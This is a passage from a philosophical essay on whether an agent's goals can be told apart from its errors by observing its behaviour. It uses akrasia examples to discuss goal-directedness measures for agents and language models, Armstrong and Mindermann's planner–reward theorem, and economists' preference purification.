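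Still, the method improves on noisy rationality when an agent leaves traces like Beth's detour. Ben leaves such a trace when he gives his sister his bank card. But on nights when he walks straight to the pub and has three drinks, he behaves just as Tom does, so even the better model has no evidence to tell them apart.

### A score for goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) use Dennett's idea to measure how strongly an agent's behaviour points to a given goal. In their example, cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right, and the mouse goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1.

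They first work out how a pursuer of cheese would behave at every level of competence, which here means using the noisy-rationality formula with every possible β. Next they pick the β that best predicts the mouse. This turns out to be the natural logarithm of 2, because the formula then gives a probability of 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8 of going towards the cheese. Finally they compare this prediction with a coin toss. The average logarithm of the probability that it gave to the mouse's actual moves is

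0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50.

For a coin toss, the figure is ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0.

We can score Ben the same way by treating each night as a choice between going home, worth 1, and a third drink, worth −1. He always has the drink, so a β of minus infinity, which makes the worse option certain, predicts him perfectly. His score is 0.69. A consistently akratic agent therefore gets the highest possible score for the goal he fails to achieve every night, and the same score for the opposite goal of having the drink.

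MacDermott and colleagues noticed this feature and defend it. The score measures how unlikely an agent's results are to be an accident, and always missing a target by accident is as unlikely as always hitting it. They also suggest a variant that makes the score negative when the agent does worse than chance. Ben then gets −0.69 for going home and 0.69 for the drink. If he gave in on eight nights out of ten, he would get −0.19 for going home, and if he gave in on half the nights, he would get 0, like someone who didn't care. The negative score is an improvement, but it doesn't show that someone is akratic, because Tom gets the same scores as Ben, and so does a man who drinks a third pint purely because he hates being at home.

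Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, developed a successor that suits akrasia better. They point out that an agent can do badly because it lacks ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has, and they want to measure only the second. Their score is

(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance).

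An agent that does its best scores 1, even if its best is poor. If going home is worth 1 to Ben and staying is worth 0, choosing at random would get him 0.5 on average, and doing his best would get him 1. He stays and gets 0, so his score is (0 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = −1.

This helps with the old worry that the akratic person can't do otherwise. Everitt and colleagues asked language models to build towers from blocks whose heights they first had to measure, and tested the abilities this required separately. Many models measured a block carefully when that was the whole task, but took fewer measurements when it was one step in building a tower. Most of the eight models tested in spring 2025 fell short of full goal-directedness, and encouraging instructions helped only a little. Similarly, Ben would leave if his sister walked in, which suggests that he has the ability to leave and isn't using it.

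But the experimenters had told the models what to build. With Ben, someone must decide that his goal is to go home, and an observer who decided it was to have the third drink would give him a perfect score of 1. So the score can show his akrasia only after someone has found out, by other means, what he thinks he should do.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, also worry about confusing goals with ability. They had a language model move through a grid towards a goal square and trained classifiers on its internal activity to recover its representation of its own position and the goal's. Its moves were broadly consistent with these represented positions. This check is useful because choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Someone who thought an apple was wax might choose a banana even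 if she prefers apples.

Knowing where an agent locates an object doesn't always show what the agent's goal is. In one version of a grid task, the grid contained a key but no door for it to open. The model still collected the key in 17 per cent of its runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. One could call this a minor second goal or a distraction, and knowing where the model located the key wouldn't settle which it was.

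Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese or just relief from hunger, and a tennis player may want to win or to win by a wide margin. However much behaviour we record, we can add another detail to the goal without contradicting it. They infer that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system.

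They are right about any fixed record. But many of these descriptions make different predictions, so an experimenter can rule some of them out by offering the mouse a different piece of cheese or feeding it first. Some finer distinctions will always remain untested, as with most scientific claims, and most of them won't matter to anyone. The distinction between what Ben pursues and what he thinks worth pursuing does matter, and a more detailed description of what he pursues would not reveal it.

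### The blue-minimising robot

In *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a robot whose behaviour closely fits a goal until circumstances change. The robot rolls forward, sweeps a camera across the scene and fires a laser at any patch that is blue enough. Anyone watching would say its goal is to rid the world of blue objects. Then someone puts it in a room where a grey projector casts a blue hologram. A robot whose goal was to reduce the amount of blue would destroy the projector, but this one shoots at the hologram instead, without effect, every time it enters the room.

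Next, someone fits the robot with a lens that inverts colours. The robot doesn't resist, and afterwards it shoots at yellow things. We could patch our description of its goal, for instance to "minimise whatever looks blue through the current lens, except for holograms", but Alexander compares this to overfitting a curve. He concludes that the robot is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". Its builders were the ones who wanted to get rid of something blue.

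The psychologists' test leads to the same conclusion. In the hologram room, firing no longer removes anything blue, but the robot keeps firing, like an overtrained rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. Orseau and colleagues' method would probably give the same result, because "fire at blue" is a very short description of the robot as a device. MacDermott and colleagues' score would be high in ordinary surroundings and lower in the hologram room. They list this sensitivity to circumstances as a limitation, and suggest that a true goal might be one that still predicts behaviour when conditions change.

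A defender of Dennett can adopt that suggestion and require an attributed goal to predict behaviour in new situations too. The forum post *grokking the intentional stance* considers this, but observes that a model which predicts well in unfamiliar conditions has to mirror what produces the behaviour, so the observer needs assumptions about how the system works inside. That seems right, but much of the stance's appeal was that the observer could ignore the system's inner workings. For example, someone who knew about the camera and the threshold could have predicted the shots at the hologram on the first visit.

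Alexander also imagines giving the robot human intelligence, but no access to its program and no control over its laser. It learns about itself by watching what it does, and concludes that its goal is to destroy blue things. After the lens goes on, it is ashamed to find itself shooting yellow things and wonders why it can't work up the will to destroy blue ones. This resembles akrasia, but the robot's "better judgement" is only a mistaken theory about its own past behaviour. Ben's better judgement can't be a theory of this kind, because if he had worked out his goals by watching himself, he would have concluded long ago that he wanted three drinks.

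In the comments under the post, one reader says that people, unlike the robot, have some further structure that we can question about what they want. Another imagines asking the robot who should decide what it wants. The robot gives a long, thoughtful answer about a smarter version of itself that is nicer to strangers, and then "goes right back to zapping blue". If such answers never affected where it pointed the laser, we would have little reason to treat them as a guide to its goals. Ben also gives good answers and then orders the third drink, but his answers do sometimes affect what he does, since he hands over his bank card in the morning and would leave if his sister came in.

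## Why behaviour alone does not separate goals from errors

Ben hands over his bank card in the morning and orders a third drink at night. To work out what he wants, an observer has to decide which of these acts expresses his goal and which is an error. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that observation alone can't settle this, even if the observer knows everything Ben does and everything he would do in any other situation.

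### Rewards and planners

Armstrong and Mindermann split an agent into two parts, a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns R into a policy, written p(R). The planner covers everything between wanting and doing, including the agent's skill, forgetfulness, bad habits and weakness for company. If R favours early nights, Ben goes home after two drinks if his planner is perfect, but stays at the bar if it makes him give in to temptation.

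The observer works backwards from Ben's policy, π, looking for a pair (p, R) with p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann make this as easy as they can by assuming that he knows the whole policy. He can then predict every action, so he would learn nothing more by watching Ben for longer. Any remaining doubt about what Ben wants isn't due to a lack of data.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner turns R into π. Let p be the planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π. Then p(R) = π.

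So Ben's behaviour fits a desire for early nights, a desire for a third drink, and a desire to sing opera that never affects what he does. It rules out no reward function, and the only planners it rules out are those that could not have produced it from any reward function.

Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling every score in a reward function, for example, doesn't change the agent's ranking, so that ambiguity is harmless. Others disappear if the observer can watch a perfectly rational agent in enough different environments. Watching Ben in more environments doesn't separate his goals from his errors, because the planner in the proof can reproduce whatever he does in them.

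This matters to anyone who wants to act on somebody else's behalf. Suppose Ana's sister chooses whether Ana spends an evening at the gym or on the sofa, and the value of each to Ana could be anywhere from −1 to 1. The wrong choice could leave Ana worse off by as much as 2. If her sister tosses a coin, the expected loss is never more than 1, and no other method guarantees a smaller one. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that if an agent's reward function could be anything, then whatever someone does on its behalf, the loss under some reward function is at least half of the largest possible loss. This is the worst case over all reward functions, including implausible ones, so it doesn't mean that Ana's sister would usually do so badly.

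### Three explanations that fit Ana perfectly

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three pairs that fit any policy whatever. They call them degenerate, because each gets its fit by a trick. Applied to Ana, who bought a gym membership and stays at home every evening, they look like this:

| Planner | What Ana wants | Her mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Produces her actual behaviour whatever her goals are | Nothing: every action scores 0 | None |
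| Greedy: always takes the action that scores highest at once | Whatever she does scores 1, and anything else scores 0 | None |
| Anti-rational: always takes the action that scores lowest at once | Whatever she does scores −1, and anything else scores 0 | Everything she does |

On the greedy reading, Ana wanted the gym membership when she bought it and wants the sofa when she sits on it. If she would go to the gym whenever a friend was waiting, then she would want to go in that situation. Her reward function is a list of what she would do in each situation. Because it scores each situation separately, nothing she did could count as inconsistent, just as nobody's shopping would be inconsistent if pears bought on Monday and pears bought on Tuesday counted as different goods.

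On the anti-rational reading, Ana always picks the worst option. She didn't want the membership, doesn't want the sofa, and would rather do anything else with her evening. This is absurd, but it predicts her behaviour exactly as well as the other two readings and the account most people would give, which is that she values fitness and gives in when she is tired.

Reversing both the planner and the reward in that account gives another account that fits equally well. The reverse of a planner p, written −p, does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Applying −p to −R gives the same policy as applying p to R, because the two reversals cancel. If Ana's behaviour fits a planner that tires easily combined with a wish to be fit, it also fits the reverse of that planner combined with a wish to be unfit.

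### The agent with the buttons

Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* gives an example in which the observer knows both an agent's behaviour and the whole program that produces it. The agent can press either of two buttons. Its whole program is to press the first repeatedly until somebody outside presses a third button, X, then press the second until somebody presses X again, and so on until it shuts off.

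Armstrong suggests three natural accounts of its goal, and the program is the same in all three. It may want to press the first button, in which case X overrides its wishes, as coercive brain surgery would. It may want to press the second, in which case X frees it, perhaps from tiresome social obligations. Or X may change which button it enjoys pressing, so that it always does what it wants at the time.

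Ben's second drink is a little like X. The drink may override his wish to go home, free him from a sense of duty he never really shared, or change what he wants for the rest of the evening. Advertising raises the same question. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a machine-learning system may influence people by showing them manipulative advertisements, then naively infer from their purchases that they really like the products.

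Some readers objected that the example proves little about people. In the comments under the original posting of *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, one reader described a pen whose tip goes in and out when you press a button, and asked what the pen's values were. The sensible answer is that the question doesn't apply, because a pen has no values. Armstrong replied that many human values, especially ones we haven't examined much, resemble the agent's, because considerations that may or may not be relevant push them one way or the other.

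The objection seems right about the button-pressing agent, which has no more of a goal than the blue-minimising robot did. If there is nothing for the three accounts to be right or wrong about, it is unsurprising that they fit equally well. But the example still shows that knowing a mechanism completely doesn't guarantee knowing a goal. Unlike the agent, Ben judges what would be best, and that judgement is a fact about him even if his trips to the pub don't reveal it.

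### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Any set of data fits many theories, and scientists normally prefer the simpler ones, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong initially hoped that this principle would rule out the three degenerate pairs.

He and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a full description of it, which mathematicians call its *Kolmogorov complexity*. They then reason as follows:

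1. Take the simplest planner and reward function that fit Ana. A short extra piece of program applies one to the other and so computes her policy.
2. Given her policy, another short piece of program builds any of the degenerate pairs. "Ignore the goals and do this" is a short instruction, and so is "score 1 for doing this and 0 for anything else".
3. So each degenerate pair is longer than the simplest pair by at most a small fixed amount, however complicated Ana is.

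Reversing a planner and its reward function takes only two minus signs, so a pair and its reverse also have nearly the same complexity.

Both results depend on the programming language. A contrived language could encode the reasonable account of Ana as a single digit and need millions of digits for every other pair. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore state their results for languages that, like ordinary ones, can express the steps above briefly.

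This result is proved, but it doesn't show that Occam's razor fails, because the same construction works on theories that nobody doubts. Astronomers explain the planets' paths by laws of motion and a set of starting positions. A rival law could ignore the starting positions and always output the actual paths, by running the ordinary calculation inside itself. It would be only slightly longer than the theory it copied. But on the usual way of turning simplicity into probability, every extra bit of program halves a theory's initial probability, so a rival 20 bits longer would start out about a million times less likely. If the reasonable account of Ana were the simplest, the razor might still favour it over the degenerate ones.

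Armstrong and Mindermann therefore need the further claim that the reasonable pair is considerably more complex than the simplest one. They argue for this but call it a conjecture. It would be hard to prove, since "reasonable" means roughly "in line with human judgements about rationality", and nobody has defined that precisely.

One of their arguments is that a reasonable account has to specify how far each of Ana's decisions falls short of the best one, in every situation she could meet. This takes a great deal of information, but much of it may already be in her policy, so the argument works only if the account needs more than her policy contains. They think it does, because people's standards of rationality vary. In one study they cite, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about the rational answer to a problem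 about risky choices, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If several standards are in use, choosing one takes information that Ana's behaviour doesn't contain. They add that thinkers have looked for a simple rule for thousands of years without finding one, which is weaker evidence, since people can overlook simple things for a long time.

The conjecture is probably true. The shortest program that reproduced everything Ana would do might well simulate something like her brain, and we have no particular reason to expect that program to contain a reward function as a separate part. We would need a rule for dividing the program into a planner and a reward function, and the degenerate rules are about as short as such rules can be.

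Even if the conjecture is false, the razor does little to rule out the reversed pair. If the two minus signs add five bits, the odds under the razor for the reasonable account over its exact opposite would be only 32 to 1, which is presumably less certainty than Ana's doctor would want.

Other ways of measuring simplicity don't obviously do better. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't rule out the planner that ignores Ana's goals, because that planner runs as fast as her policy does. Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. That excludes the three degenerate pairs, but one could still treat Ana as indifferent on weekdays and greedy at weekends, and adjust the division until the planner and reward function were equally complex. When Armstrong's post was republished in a series, Rohin Shah cautioned that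 the proof is about Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't clearly extend to every method of penalising complicated explanations, though Shah takes it as a sign that the others would fail too.

### Adding a few obvious constraints

A commenter under the reposted version thought common sense was enough to discard the anti-rational reading, since he had used a knife that morning to make a sandwich when he could have stabbed himself. Armstrong agreed that any particular bad reading is easy to discard, but he thought a vast number of others would remain, many of them simpler than the right one. He also thought that adding examples until only the right one was left would in effect mean writing it out by hand. The commenter replied that the failure of one constraint, simplicity, is little evidence about the others that people might try.

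The commenter has a point about the post's title, since people can be assigned any values whatsoever only if we assume nothing about them. But his sandwich example counts against the anti-rational reading only if we assume he didn't want to stab himself, and that assumption comes from our general view of what people want, not from what he did with the knife.

Another commenter proposed looking for a simple reward function and a planner that pursues it effectively. This excludes all three degenerate pairs. The greedy one fails because its reward function is as complicated as Ana's whole policy. However, the commenter noticed that the method tends to pick out things that are only means to a goal. A father who works overtime to pay for his daughter's education would probably appear to want money, because his behaviour is very effective at getting it and "money" is a simpler goal than everything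 he wants for her.

### Asking people, and looking inside them

Asking Ben what he wants doesn't settle the question, because a policy includes what a person says as well as what he orders, so the theorem also covers his answer. On the greedy reading, Ben scores 1 for having the third drink and 1 for telling his sister that he shouldn't have had it, so neither is a mistake, and the remark isn't a report of anything.

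To treat Ben's words as evidence, the observer has to assume that people usually mean what they say about their goals when they have no reason to lie. This is an assumption about the planner, because it concerns how Ben's goals lead to his speech. Somebody who thinks that procrastinators are protecting their reputations makes a different assumption, and both fit everything Ben says. The assumption that he is sincere is a good one, and conversation would be impossible without something like it, but it needs limits. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people describe their own values differently depending on the order of the questions, and that they have trouble seeing their own biases.

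Brain data might seem more promising, since the theorem concerns only what people do. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a poker player, Alice, who has to call or fold. Only one possible hand beats hers, but Bob is playing as confidently as if he had it. She calls. She may want the money and trust her cards, or she may trust Bob's confidence and want to charm him by letting him win. Suppose we could read the program she follows. If it has her call when her cards make a win likely, she seems to want the money, and if it has her call when Bob's manner makes a loss likely, she seems to want to charm him.

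This works only if the parts of the program are what they appear to be. A programmer has named one part of the program "chance of winning", but nobody has labelled the parts of a brain, so a neuroscientist would need a rule for deciding which process counts as the goal and which counts as the estimate. Steven Byrnes made much the same point in a comment to Armstrong. He guessed that even a perfect model of a brain wouldn't help without a further function that takes the model and returns the person's beliefs, preferences and biases.

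Philosophers and psychologists have proposed several such rules. Schroeder identifies desires with states of the reward system, while a follower of Watson would look for whatever produces a person's evaluations. The two could agree on every fact about Carl's brain and still disagree about whether he wants cocaine.

Still, facts about how a person's brain works can rule out many pairs of planner and reward function. The greedy pair describes someone who consults an enormous list of scores and never looks ahead, and the anti-rational pair describes someone who works out what would be best in order to avoid it. Ana's brain almost certainly does neither. If we require a planner and a reward function to correspond to the processes that produce her behaviour, we can reject both pairs without deciding what is good for her. That mostly leaves the older disagreement about whether her urges or her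 verdicts should count as what she wants.

### Assumptions that people share

People judge one another's goals and mistakes every day, and they often agree. The theorem applies to their judgements as much as to a computer's, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions*. The assumptions concern which goals people are likely to have and what counts as being roughly rational.

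People may conclude that Ben's third drink was a mistake because they assume that regret is usually a sign of error and that a decision made sober counts for more than one made after two drinks. On the same assumptions, Tom wanted his third drink, since he has no regrets and never planned to leave. An economist who assumes that people always choose what they most want will agree about Tom, but will conclude that Ben wanted his third drink too.

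Agreement in such judgements shows that people make the same assumptions, but the assumptions could be wrong. They may also be less widely shared than they seem. One commenter on Armstrong's post observed that people read each other's intentions well mainly within groups of similar people, and thought that interactions between random strangers would be mostly puzzling.

Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison fits only partly, because whether Ben thinks he should go home is a fact about Ben, and "people usually mean what they say" is a claim about psychology, though one we can't test without relying on other claims of the same kind. We come closer to Hume's gap when we know both Ben's verdict and his craving, and have to decide which one a friend should help him satisfy.

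### When the observer knows how the agent errs

The theorem places no restrictions on the planner. In practice, researchers assume they know something about it and ask how much behaviour then reveals about an agent's goals. Skalse and Abate make the strong assumption that the observer knows exactly how the agent discounts the future and how often it makes errors, and has unlimited data on its behaviour. They also assume that the agent's tasks always end after a limited number of steps.

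Even this isn't enough if the agent discounts hyperbolically. The numbers that explained Ana's behaviour were −1 for buying the membership, −16 for exercising and 30 for having exercised. A second woman, Nina, enjoys owning a membership card (1), mildly dislikes exercise (−1) and gets nothing out of having exercised (0). If both discount in the same way and don't foresee that their preferences will change, each values buying at 1 more than going home in January, and exercising at 1 less than going home in the evening. In the noisy model, these differences determine how likely each choice is, so the two women behave identically, including how often they exercise.

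But they would want different things if they stopped discounting. Ana would buy the membership and exercise, while Nina would buy the card and go home. Making them both go to the gym would help only Ana. Skalse and Abate prove that such pairs exist in nearly every environment. For any reward function, another produces the same behaviour in a hyperbolic discounter but different behaviour in an agent who discounts exponentially at a given rate, unless the two agents discount the first period of waiting equally.

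The theorem applies to agents compared within one environment. An observer who could change the environment might tell the two women apart, for example by closing the gym while still selling the cards. Nina would still be inclined to buy one, but Ana wouldn't.

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines the value of intervening when a person's error lies in what they notice. Suppose Dora picks one of two cafés every day and learns from experience which is better. One serves a good lunch 80 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent, but she fails to notice half of the good lunches. She will behave exactly like a woman who notices everything in a town where the cafés serve good lunches 40 and 20 per cent of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer who sees only which café she chooses can do no better than guess which of the two women they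 are watching. In their simulations, several statistical methods did no better than a coin toss.

An observer has a better chance of detecting confirmation bias. Suppose that the surer Dora is that a café is good, the more likely she is to remember a bad lunch there as a good one. She may then keep choosing the worse café forever. To test for this bias, the observer arranges for her favourite café to serve her one bad lunch after another. An unbiased customer soon goes elsewhere, but Dora keeps coming back. Biechy and colleagues prove that, if the bias is strong enough and the customer starts out confident enough, a finite run of failures separates biased from unbiased customers as reliably as one likes. In simulations, 16 rounds were enough when the observer also controlled which option the customer took, and 27 when the customer chose freely.

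The same test is useless if Dora overlooks half of the good lunches but notices every bad one, because she would learn the same thing from a run of bad lunches as her double in the other town. Nobody yet knows whether observation alone could reveal confirmation bias, or which interventions would reveal other fixed distortions.

These users are simulated, and they learn and choose by particular statistical rules. Biechy and colleagues warn that real people would hardly put up with 16 failures in a row, and they think researchers should never fabricate outcomes. The model also assumes that everybody wants good lunches. A woman who kept returning to a bad café because she liked the waiter would fail the test without being biased. So intervention can expose a mistaken belief once the goal is known, but finding the goal and the error together is harder.

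### How economists pin preferences down

Economists face the same problem when they infer preferences from a series of decisions, a method they call *dynamic discrete choice*. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares this method with the machine-learning approach. The two fields separately derived nearly the same formula for how likely each choice is, which is the formula behind noisy rationality. They explain the randomness differently, however. Some machine-learning researchers treat it as error. In the economists' models, people always choose what is best for them, and their choices look random because the observer can't see everything they care about.

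Suppose Ben began to go home on three nights out of ten. One researcher could say that he values the third drink more than going home and left by mistake on those three nights. An economist could say that he made no mistakes and left because he was tired or the company was dull. The formula gives the same probabilities either way, so a good fit can't show whether Ben makes mistakes.

Rawat and Rust also give a reward function that fits any behaviour perfectly. It scores each action by the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it. For Ben, this makes the third drink worth ln 0.7 = −0.36 and going home worth ln 0.3 = −1.20. Putting these scores into the formula returns the original probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. This is a noisy version of the greedy reading of Ana, since it only rewrites what Ben does as a set of scores.

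To get a more informative answer, economists add assumptions. They often assume that people's beliefs about the future match the actual probabilities, and that the economist already knows how much people discount future rewards. They may also fix the reward of one option in every situation, for example by setting the value of doing nothing at 0. Given these assumptions, behaviour determines all the other rewards. Rawat and Rust stress that fixing a reward this way can cause serious errors. If the chosen value is wrong, the model still fits the data perfectly, but the rewards it infers are wrong, and its predictions about what people will do under a new policy may be wrong too.

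Some predictions are still reliable, because every reward function that fits the behaviour makes them. The owner of Ana's gym could therefore get a reliable forecast from a model that is wrong about what she wants, but that model would not explain Ana's behaviour to her sister. All of these methods also assume that the agent chooses what is best by her own standards. An economist who uses them assumes from the start that Ben's third drink is not a failure, so the results cannot be evidence for that.

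### Predicting what an agent will do somewhere new

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that an observer who knows an agent's goal for certain often still can't predict the rest of its behaviour. They consider an artificial agent that acts on an internal model of the world and always picks the action it expects to turn out best. In the setting where the observer watches it, the agent's beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct. The observer also sees how well each action turns out by the agent's own measure.

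In Bellot and colleagues' main example, an agent chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also affects. An observer wants to predict which treatment it will choose for patients taking another drug that holds their blood pressure at a set level. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the disease that both fit everything the observer has seen. In one model, the first treatment would succeed for 20 per cent of the new patients and the second for 80 per cent, while in the other the rates are 80 and 40 per cent. The agent could believe either model, so the observer can't tell which treatment it will choose, even though he knows exactly what it is trying to achieve.

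An observer can sometimes use an agent's behaviour to rule out an action in new circumstances, and Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition for when this is possible. The condition is easier to meet if the new circumstances were already common in the old setting, or if the observer has watched the agent in several settings. If the agent learns only that something has changed, but not how, the observer can't rule out any action.

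They also relax their assumptions one at a time. Their limits become looser if the agent's beliefs are only roughly correct, or if it settles for an action that is nearly the best. If what the agent pursues is only correlated with what the observer measures, he can still draw some conclusions if he knows how strong the correlation is. If he doesn't, he can't infer anything from the agent's past behaviour about what it will do in the new setting. Predicting whether Ana would use a new gym on the ground floor of her building is harder still, because there is no record of how well each of her evenings at home turned out by her own measure. The observer would first have to decide whether that measure is her comfort at eight o'clock or her opinion the next morning.

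## Idealised preferences: what the agent would want under better conditions

An observer might trust neither Ana's comfort at eight o'clock nor her opinion the next morning, because at eight she is tired and by morning she has forgotten how tired she was. He could instead ask what she would want if she were rested, well informed and thinking clearly. The answer would be an *idealised preference*, which is what an agent would want, or would want for herself, under specified better conditions. Economists and philosophers use idealised preferences to work out what is good for people who choose badly.

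### Purified preferences

Economists turned to idealised preferences because actual ones proved unstable. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe an experiment with coffee mugs. Some students chose between a mug and various sums of money. Others were given a mug and said at which prices they would sell it. Both groups could leave with either the mug or the money, but the median value of the mug was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. Owning a mug is hardly a good reason to value it more than twice as much, but the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

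Richard Thaler, one of the economists who ran the experiment, later wrote with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein about a cafeteria where customers tend to take whatever is most prominent on the counter. The director has to display something prominently, so she can't avoid influencing them. Nor can she simply give them what they prefer, because their preferences depend on the display. Thaler and Sunstein want her to make the customers "better off, as judged by themselves". They base this judgement on the decisions people would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

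Daniel Hausman calls this kind of reconstruction *preference purification*. It has four premises:

- People's choices vary with features of the situation that have little to do with their interests.
- The variation comes from errors, which are due to limited attention, information, cognitive ability or self-control.
- Without these errors, people's choices would reveal preferences that stay the same from one situation to another.
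- Those preferences express people's own judgements of what is good for them, so an economist who wants to benefit people should try to satisfy them.

In some cases all four are plausible. Energy companies, for example, sell the same product under complicated tariffs, and many customers fail to pick the cheapest. Infante and colleagues accept that this is a mistake, since nearly everyone would rather pay less for the same thing. But price ranks the tariffs independently of anyone's opinion, and there is no comparable standard for ranking cake and fruit.

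Some economists have turned purification into a calculation. Han Bleichrodt and two colleagues consider a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. She has the patient's answers to a survey about risky choices, but they conflict with expected utility theory, which values a gamble by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. The best-known conflict of this kind is the Allais paradox, which involves four gambles:

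| | Chance of $2,500,000 | Chance of $500,000 | Chance of nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gamble 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Gamble 2 | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| Gamble 3 | 0 | 11% | 89% |
| Gamble 4 | 10% | 0 | 90% |

Many people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2, but gamble 4 to gamble 3. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, preferring gamble 1 to gamble 2 means that

*u*(500,000) > 0.1 × *u*(2,500,000) + 0.89 × *u*(500,000),

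which simplifies to 0.11 × *u*(500,000) > 0.1 × *u*(2,500,000). But anyone for whom that is true should also prefer gamble 3 to gamble 4.

Bleichrodt and his colleagues model such answers with a theory in which people give probabilities uneven weights, so that the step from 99 to 100 per cent matters more than the step from 10 to 11. They treat the uneven weights as a bias, replace them with the true probabilities, and choose for the patient on that basis. Infante and colleagues question whether this is an error. Someone who has just read that an outcome has a 1 per cent chance doesn't believe that the chance is higher. She has chosen *as if* she held a false belief, but only by the standard of expected utility theory, and it doesn't follow that she reasoned from one. Infante and colleagues don't object if a doctor adjusts the answers because the doctor needs a consistent model, provided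 that the doctor doesn't claim to have discovered what the patient really wanted.

### The agent inside the shell

Purification also seems to need a strange picture of people in which, as Infante and colleagues describe it, each of us contains a perfectly rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts what she sees and does. They know of no psychological theory that supports this. Psychologists can use what draws a customer's attention to explain both why he takes the cake when it is prominent and why he takes the fruit on other days, and calling one of these choices correct adds nothing to either explanation.

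They also question whether choices vary because of errors. Joe, an ordinary customer, takes either cake or fruit, whichever is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner has the same feelings as Joe, but also Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows everything that fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But he can work out which is better overall only if there is a correct way for him to weigh health against enjoyment, and nobody has shown that there is. If there isn't, he feels drawn to the more prominent item, as Joe does, and makes no error in reasoning by taking it.

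If a rational agent had to settle on a ranking and keep to it, SuperReasoner would have to make one up. The cafeteria director couldn't claim to be respecting Joe's judgement by following that ranking, because Joe never had it, even as a hidden preference.

Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, questions whether purification needs an inner agent. He describes a customer who generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman thinks these ordinary facts are enough to show that the customer would prefer the fruit if he were thinking clearly.

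*On the Econ within* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden 2016), a reply to Hausman that reuses his title, adds some details about Joe. In this version, Joe cares about his health but also about small pleasures, and thinks there is a place in life for spontaneity. In front of the mirror, he regrets the cake. But if he had arrived at the cafeteria with too little money for cake, he might have regretted having to eat fruit. To side with Joe at the mirror, Hausman needs a reason to think that Joe at the counter weighs things wrongly. Asking Joe which is his true self may not help, because his answer could also depend on where he is when asked.

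This works for Joe, but not everyone is so evenly divided. While ordering his third drink, Ben thinks he should go home, and the next day he still thinks he should have. The students with the mugs had probably never thought about what a mug was worth to them, so they had no settled view that a distortion could hide.

Thoma's *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2020) presents the general problem as a dilemma. If purified preferences are states of mind that people already have, then everyone who chooses inconsistently acts against a preference she has at the time, and every inconsistency is a case of weakness of will. That is hard to believe of someone who makes the Allais choices. If purified preferences are only what people would want in better conditions, they may have little to do with what people want as they are. If Thoma already had all publicly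 available information, she might never want to read again, but this shows nothing about whether reading is in her interests now.

### Coherence, values and intentions

Defenders of purification can give up the inner agent and keep only the standard she was supposed to meet. The philosopher John Broome and others have studied *structural rationality*, which concerns how well a person's attitudes fit together, however she came by them. Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy and believes both that this requires him to take the fruit and that the choice is up to him. If he doesn't intend to take the fruit, his attitudes don't fit together. On this view, his purified preferences are those of a hypothetical Joe who meets every requirement of structural rationality with the fewest changes to his actual attitudes.

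This proposal is weak because Joe can usually become coherent in more than one way. He could start intending to take the fruit or stop intending to stay healthy, and each is a single change. A defender can break the tie by appealing to something outside Joe's attitudes, such as the fact that people generally do better when they are healthy. This is reasonable for a doctor who wants to know what is good for Joe, but it doesn't do much to show what Joe wants, because the deciding fact is about people in general.

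DesRoches, in *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioural Welfare Economics*, bases Joe's true preferences on what Joe himself is committed to valuing. Joe may be committed to the value of his health, meaning that he cares about it, continues to care about it across situations, and thinks on reflection that he has good reason to. If so, his true preferences are the ones that fit a plan based on this commitment. The plan covers many meals, so it can include some cake. Joe makes a mistake only when he departs from the plan without a good enough reason.

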